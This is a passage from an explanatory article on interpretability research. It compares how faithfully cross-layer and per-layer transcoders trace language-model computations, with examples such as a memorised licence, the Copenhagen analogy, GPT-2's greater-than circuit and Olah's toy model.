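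The CLT graph also has a latent that promotes "sell" and one that fires at the commas in this list of verbs. But most of their input comes directly from latents in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or fire on nearly everything. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. In this graph, the model appears only to look up a memorised sentence.

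They then checked whether the missing group matters outside the licence. The group fired where they expected on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. When they steered against it, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on an invented licence shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing". The latents therefore affect the model's choice of verb form in text it can't have memorised. They also seem narrower than their label, since they missed nine of the 20 lists.

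This is better evidence than the share of activity in early layers, because it concerns a particular feature and includes interventions on the model. It doesn't settle which graph is right, though, because a direction can change the output when a researcher intervenes on it even if the model makes little use of it on the original sentence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a shallow lookup, in which case the per-layer transcoders added steps that the model doesn't perform.

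A missing latent can also have other causes, such as a dictionary that is too small. One reader said the case shows only that this CLT missed this feature. Lange agreed that the point was that CLTs miss features in the middle of a computation, and argued that the sparsity penalty makes such failures systematic. One example can't show that the failures are systematic, and he said they were working on more examples.

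### Copenhagen, Denmark and Copenhagen again

Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced CLTs, had already described a similar problem. They gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The graph from the per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path made up entirely of "Copenhagen" latents. The CLT replaces all of them with latents in the first layer it covers. This makes the graph easier to read and more robust, because if one of the seven per-layer transcoders lacks a "Copenhagen" latent, a researcher can't trace the path back any further.

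But the per-layer graph also shows "Copenhagen" latents activating a "Denmark" latent, after which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents keep strengthening each other. The CLT graph can't show this loop. Suppose the model adds to "Copenhagen" at layer 10 only because "Denmark" was active at layer 9. Removing "Denmark" at layer 9 would then stop the addition. In the CLT, an early "Copenhagen" latent makes the same addition whether or not "Denmark" is active. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the loop exists in the original model. The per-layer graph is evidence for the loop but not proof, because it too describes a substitute for the original model.

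### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested more generally whether attribution graphs predict what happens in the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each latent in the graph and measured how much the activations of later latents changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigns to each pair of latents. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph orders the effects perfectly. A latent's influence along all paths predicted its effect on the output better than its activation or its direct link to the output did.

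This is good evidence that the graphs contain causal information, but a rank correlation measures only the order of the effects, not their size, and the comparison ignored their sign. Some of the agreement is also automatic, as in the Dallas experiments.

The test is also bad at finding skipped steps, because it removes only latents that the CLT has. If the model computes C from A through B, but the CLT computes C directly from A, removing A weakens C in both. The graph's prediction is then correct even though B is missing. To find the error, a researcher has to change B without changing A, which requires identifying B by other means, such as a per-layer transcoder or the model's neurons.

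In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, and compared how the residual stream changed at later layers. They changed upstream latents, added latents' encoder directions, or added random directions, while keeping attention patterns fixed in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that cosine similarity, the error would be $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ even if the change predicted by the replacement model had the ideal length, so most of the error seems to come from the direction.

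With each further layer, the predicted direction of the effects became gradually less accurate, and the errors in their predicted size grew until the size could be completely wrong. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they were slightly worse at predicting direction and especially likely to get the size wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the sizes go wrong because the local replacement model doesn't recalculate the normalisation, which would dampen large changes in the original model. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a coarse level but predict effects many layers later much less well.

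Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest per-layer transcoders, errors then accumulated somewhat faster than in CLTs, perhaps because a change has to pass through more latents. This test therefore gives no reason to trust their longer chains more than those of CLTs.

### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Researchers can also check a CLT by applying it to a computation already studied by other means, such as the "greater-than" mechanism in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that together promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT trained on the same model, with 49,152 latents at each of 12 layers. Its replacement model predicted the right token 59% of the time, with an average of 79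 active latents.

Goodfire used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" to select the most influential latents. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each latent promoted every possible ending. A neuron that compares two numbers should promote a different range of endings when the starting year changes.

The latent with the strongest link to "18" promotes endings above 12, and especially those above 60, for almost any starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other latents are very narrow: one is active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. Goodfire compares the narrowest ones to special cases in a lookup table. One influential latent even promotes small numbers, which makes an earlier year more likely.

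The CLT also revealed things that the earlier analysis had not reported. For example, one latent promotes even endings after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it fires before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons".

These results fit the idea that a CLT breaks a general comparison into many specific cases. They don't directly show that it skips a step, since Goodfire did not train per-layer transcoders for comparison or test the latents by intervening on GPT-2. The method also selects all the latents using a single prompt, which favours narrow ones. It considers each latent in isolation, but several that look wrong individually could add up to a correct comparison. Selecting latents over many prompts, as the earlier study did for neurons, might give a cleaner circuit.

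### Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

A per-layer transcoder has to predict each MLP's output from that MLP's own input, so it can't skip a whole layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that this greatly limits how far the transcoder's steps can differ from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be using the same algorithm.

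But a transcoder can still read the wrong inputs within a layer. In the XOR network, the residual stream before the second MLP contains $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ as well as the intermediate values $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. A per-layer transcoder could use four lookup latents there and ignore the intermediate values. Only one lookup latent would be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty would be the same as for the correct latent. The trained transcoder did read the intermediate values, but its loss didn't require it to.

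Olah built an example in which a per-layer transcoder misrepresents the original network's computation. The network computes the absolute value of each input separately, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learned these units almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single data point, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder developed a latent that fires only on this point and produces all three outputs, and the ordinary latents stopped firing on it. Activating one latent instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty, but the original network still computes the three absolute values separately for this point.

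A simplified latent of this kind is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which is 1 on the repeated data point. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original network lowers only the first output, but the latent falls to 0.9 and lowers all three. The transcoder therefore reproduces the outputs on the repeated data point but misrepresents which inputs each output depends on.

Olah proposes penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian (the slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs) and the MLP's. In the toy example, this removed the latent for the repeated data point, but some other latents remained slightly off. The method may be harder to apply in a real model because, if features share neurons in superposition, the MLP's slopes include accidental effects that a good transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah calls the results very preliminary.

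In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for signs of this problem in 13 openly available per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many latents nearly copy single MLP neurons. They counted a latent as a match if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron. Matching latents make up a small share of most dictionaries but fire often. In late layers, they typically account for about half of all activity. In the Gemma 3 transcoders, this share rises from 58% in the smallest model tested to 83% in the largest.

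These latents are also the most faithful by their measure. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The matching latents alone reached the same value, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. Olah's point about superposition applies here too, so a low score doesn't prove that a latent is wrong. But the other latents were also less likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder with a different random seed.

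In late layers, then, much of a per-layer graph corresponds to real units of the model. For example, removing the contributions of the latents that match 28 neurons known to be important for addition in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This correspondence makes per-layer transcoders safer for late steps, but it also raises the question of whether to use the neurons themselves instead. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and corrected each MLP's output with a learned linear map. The result matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

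They also did a preliminary analysis of two CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more of a latent's decoder weight is in later layers, the less the latent resembles any single neuron, with correlations from $-0.59$ to $-0.93$ depending on the model and layer. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections aren't faithful to the model. However, a feature that several layers produce together shouldn't resemble one neuron either, so the same correlation could appear in a CLT that works as intended.

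Neurons provide the least support for per-layer transcoders in early layers, where latents that match a neuron are much rarer. A model would also combine neighbouring words such as "hot" and "dog" in these layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and chose the latent and the neuron that best detected each one. The latent's strongest activation was on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron's in almost none. Transcoders can therefore find clean latents for combinations that no single neuron represents, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself treats these combinations as features.
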